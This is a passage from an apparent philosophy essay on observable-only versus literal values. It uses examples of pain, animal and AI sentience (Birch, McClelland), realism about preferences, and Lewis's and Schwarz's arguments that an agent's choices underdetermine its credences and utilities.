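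Van Fraassen regarded the father's final decision as rational. Many readers will think that the creature was still Gregor and that his family let him die. If they are right, the father made a terrible mistake about someone he had encountered every day for months. Direct encounters evidently don't protect people from such mistakes, and they give little guidance about a creature or machine when people disagree about whether there is anyone to encounter.

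### Two patients who behave alike

Suppose two patients groan at the same moments, answer every question in the same way and will recover equally quickly. The first is in pain. The second feels nothing, because of a difference among his nerve cells that has no effect on anything he does. Nobody will ever scan their brains. The nurse has one dose of a painkiller, which would end the groaning of whichever patient received it. She also has a drug that would silence the first patient without relieving his pain and leave him with no memory of it. (The first half of this is not imaginary. In the 1940s, some surgeons used curare, which paralyses people but doesn't stop them feeling, as though it were an anaesthetic. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed the case in 1978.)

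The table gives the utility of each option for four nurses. It assumes that pain is unobservable when it makes no difference to behaviour.

| What the nurse wants | Painkiller for the first patient | Painkiller for the second patient | Silencing drug for the first patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal: less pain | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Observable-only: less groaning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reduced to behaviour: "less pain", meaning less groaning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
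| Reduced to bodily states: "less pain", meaning fewer of the bodily states that go with pain | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third nurses would act alike, but after giving the first patient the silencing drug, only the second nurse would admit that he was still in agony.

The fourth nurse uses an analysis closer to Hempel's and agrees with the first about these patients. The two nurses would disagree about a *zombie*, philosophers' term for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person in pain but feels nothing. The first nurse would see no reason to give a zombie the painkiller, but the fourth would treat the zombie like anyone else in that bodily state. Materialists deny that zombies are possible, so the zombie case doesn't require them to choose between the two nurses.

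The first nurse may not know which patient is in pain. If her credence is 0.5 for each, giving the painkiller to either has an expected utility of 5, so she would still prefer it to the silencing drug, which has an expected utility of 0. A reliable brain scan would raise her expected utility to 10, so she would give up anything worth less than 5 to have one, while the second nurse would give up nothing.

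Most people would want the first nurse or the fourth to look after them. This preference is much better evidence against observable-only values than a wish about the number of atoms in the universe, which people can easily dismiss as eccentric. An empiricist about value could answer that the first patient's pain is observable because he observes it himself. That would save observable-only values, and they would then include exactly what the first nurse cares about. It would also mean that an agent designed to care only about observable things would need to know which beings have feelings.

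### Agnosticism about animals and AI systems

Doctors can usually infer what patients feel from how they act because people have similar bodies and brains. The inference is weaker for other animals. In 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported an experiment in which they gave small electric shocks to hermit crabs inside their shells. The crabs left less preferred types of shell more readily than preferred ones. A simple reflex wouldn't depend on the quality of the shell, so the result suggests that the crabs weighed the shock against keeping a shell they wanted, though it doesn't show that the shock felt bad.

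In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed a way to make decisions without settling such questions. By "sentience" he means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. He calls an animal or system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if we know enough about the animal or system to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. He argues that precautions should be proportionate to those risks, and that panels of ordinary citizens should judge what is proportionate. A panel does not have to assign a probability to a crab being sentient, but it still has to compare a possible harm to the crab with a definite burden on fishermen, so it faces the difficulties of acting on a vague credence.

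Precautions of this kind mainly make sense for people with literal values. A fishmonger who cared only about crabs' observable behaviour could accept that they are probably sentient and still ask why that should matter to him.

Evidence from behaviour is harder to use with AI systems. Developers train large language models on huge amounts of text in which people describe their pains and pleasures, so a model can produce convincing descriptions of feelings whether or not it has any. Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews call this the "gaming problem". A crab that guards a good shell, by contrast, hasn't learned to do so by imitating human accounts of suffering. The gaming problem makes what a language model says about its feelings poor evidence for or against its having any, and this applies equally to a model trained to deny having them.

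Tom McClelland defends a more thorough agnosticism in *Agnosticism about Artificial Consciousness* (2025). He argues that a verdict on whether an AI is conscious should rest on solid scientific evidence, and that nearly all the evidence about consciousness comes from studying living organisms. Some researchers think the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness, and others think it requires something biological. Both camps can explain the human data, because humans have both the organisation and the biology. McClelland thinks each camp claims to know more than the evidence supports.

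McClelland's agnosticism resembles van Fraassen's in that both concern rival theories that fit the same observations. But McClelland thinks people *ought* to suspend judgment when the evidence doesn't settle the question, whereas van Fraassen's voluntarism doesn't require this. On van Fraassen's view, a person convinced that her chatbot has feelings and a neighbour convinced that it doesn't can both be rational. That seems too permissive if they have to agree on a law about chatbots.

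In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), Birch warned that millions of users may attribute human-like consciousness to systems that only play a role, and that developers may create an alien form of consciousness that nobody recognises. Measures against one danger can worsen the other, since telling users that their chatbot certainly has no inner life discourages anyone from checking. Eric Schwitzgebel expects that people will soon build systems that are conscious according to some leading theories but not others, without being able to tell which theories are right. Developers have taken a few easy precautions. In August 2025, Anthropic let some of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, in case the models had any welfare to protect. It cited signs of apparent distress in tests, though the gaming problem makes such evidence hard to interpret.

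### Whether preferences are real

The nurses' values are also hidden. A hospital manager who watched the second and third nurses all day might never learn that they want different things. In 2016, the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List compared preferences with electrons and electromagnetic fields. They defended *mentalism*, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states that explain people's choices, against behaviourism, which is out of fashion in psychology but still influential in economics.

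Moscati (2021) reviewed the dispute in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote that someone prefers one option to another if and only if she would choose it, given the opportunity. Critics reply that choices also depend on beliefs, and that economists often assume preferences between situations that nobody can choose. In game theory, for example, a player has preferences between outcomes that depend on what her opponents do. This matters for the agent with the trap, which can want the electron to stay even when it can do nothing to affect the outcome.

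Dietrich and List argue that we should accept the entities to which our best scientific theories are committed. On their view, if the best theories of choice refer to preferences, then preferences are real. Moscati objects that this makes everything in a successful decision theory real by fiat. He also doubts that there is a single best theory. Some psychologists explain choices by simple rules of thumb and never mention preferences, so if theirs is the best theory, the rules are real rather than the preferences. A similar objection applies to electrons, but philosophers usually invented the rival theories that do without electrons, whereas the rules of thumb are part of a working research programme.

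Some defences of behaviourism don't deny that people have minds. Johanna Thoma argues that economists do well to treat psychological processes as a black box, because this lets them avoid controversial claims about matters they know little about. Moscati notes that she says less about what they lose by doing so. The loss may be small for someone predicting how shoppers respond to a price, but it could be large for someone who gives an artificial agent a goal about an electron, because the agent may turn out to care only about the needle on the measuring instrument.

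"Mentalism" may also be the wrong name for realism about a machine's preferences. Francesco Guala treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs, and thinks psychological mechanisms underlie them in humans but not in committees, jellyfish or robots. On his account, a robot could prefer the electron to stay in its trap without having a mind. We could then be realists about what it values and remain agnostic about whether it feels anything.

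Moscati regards the dispute as a local version of the one between scientific realists and antirealists. If that is right, one could be a constructive empiricist about preferences. Such a person would read "the agent wants the electron in the trap" literally but believe only that the claim fits everything the agent observably does. She could predict the agent's behaviour as well as a mentalist can. She couldn't be confident that the agent literally has values, but neither could a mentalist if choices are the only evidence.

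### What choices reveal about the unobserved

*Representation theorems* in decision theory, such as Savage's, seem to show that an agent's choices determine its credences and, apart from the choice of scale, its utilities. David Lewis thought that choices fall far short of determining either. Schwarz (2012), in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, tried to reconcile the theorems with Lewis's view.

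Lewis's argument, as Schwarz reconstructs it, starts by sorting possible worlds into cells, so that two worlds are in the same cell if the agent performs exactly the same acts in both. Let C(S | A) be the agent's credence that the world is in cell S if it performs act A, and let v(S) be the average utility of the worlds in S, weighted by credence. The expected utility of the act is then

EU(A) = Σ C(S | A) · v(S)

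We can therefore redistribute credence and utility among the worlds within a cell without changing any choice, as long as the cell's total credence and average utility stay the same. Schwarz's example is the colour of emeralds that nobody ever observes. If each cell contains some worlds where these emeralds are green and some where they are blue, we can move all the credence in each cell to its blue worlds and adjust their utilities to keep the cell's average the same. An interpretation on which the agent is certain that unobserved emeralds are blue therefore fits its choices just as well as the ordinary one.

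The same trick works for the agent that can leave its electron in a leaky trap or move it to a safe one.

| Interpretation of the agent | Credence in a leak | Left, and it stays | Left, and it leaks | Moved | Expected utility of leaving | Expected utility of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to keep the electron | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| It is sure of a leak | 1 | Anything | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
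| It is sure there will be no leak | 0 | 7 | Anything | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| It cares only about which act it performs | 0.3 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The agent moves the electron on every interpretation. The last interpretation, added here to Schwarz's examples, turns a literal value into an observable-only one. If Lewis's argument is sound, we can reinterpret any agent this way if its acts do not settle the hidden facts, so its choices can never prove that it has literal values.

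Savage's theory seems to avoid this by allowing more acts. One gamble could lead to a good outcome if unobserved emeralds are green and a bad one if they are blue, and a second could do the reverse. An agent that prefers the first gamble must think green is more likely. But Schwarz doubts that all the acts Savage needs are possible. The theory requires every outcome to have an act that guarantees it whatever the world is like. It also requires different acts to lead to the same outcome, which is impossible if outcomes are complete worlds, because the worlds will differ in what the agent did.

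An agent with literal values makes the first problem worse. If "the electron is in the trap" is one of the outcomes it cares about, Savage's theory needs an act that produces this outcome even in the state where the electron has escaped. We could avoid such impossible acts by offering prizes unrelated to electrons, such as money. The agent's gambles might then reveal its credence that the electron has escaped, provided it values the money equally either way, but they wouldn't reveal whether it minds the escape.

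Schwarz left the matter undecided. Lewis's argument relies on evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by how likely each world is given that one performs it. The argument doesn't carry over directly to causal decision theory, where one can't adjust credences about the state of the world separately for each act. Schwarz guessed that somebody could adapt it. But he also thought that, under causal decision theory, bets might reveal an agent's beliefs about unobserved emeralds with only modest further assumptions. One candidate was that an agent generally values a state equally whatever choices led to it. This would rule out interpreting the agent as caring only about which act it performs, but it would also misdescribe people who care about keeping their promises.

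Lewis's own solution was to add a constraint that doesn't come from the agent's choices. He thought that, other things being equal, we should interpret people as having attitudes about natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities between things. This favours green over gerrymandered alternatives. It might even favour electrons over needles, since being an electron is about as natural a property as physicists have found, while being a needle within a certain band depends on where somebody painted the band. That would be a surprising reason to credit an agent with literal values, and it would not help a constructive empiricist who has no opinion on whether there are electrons.
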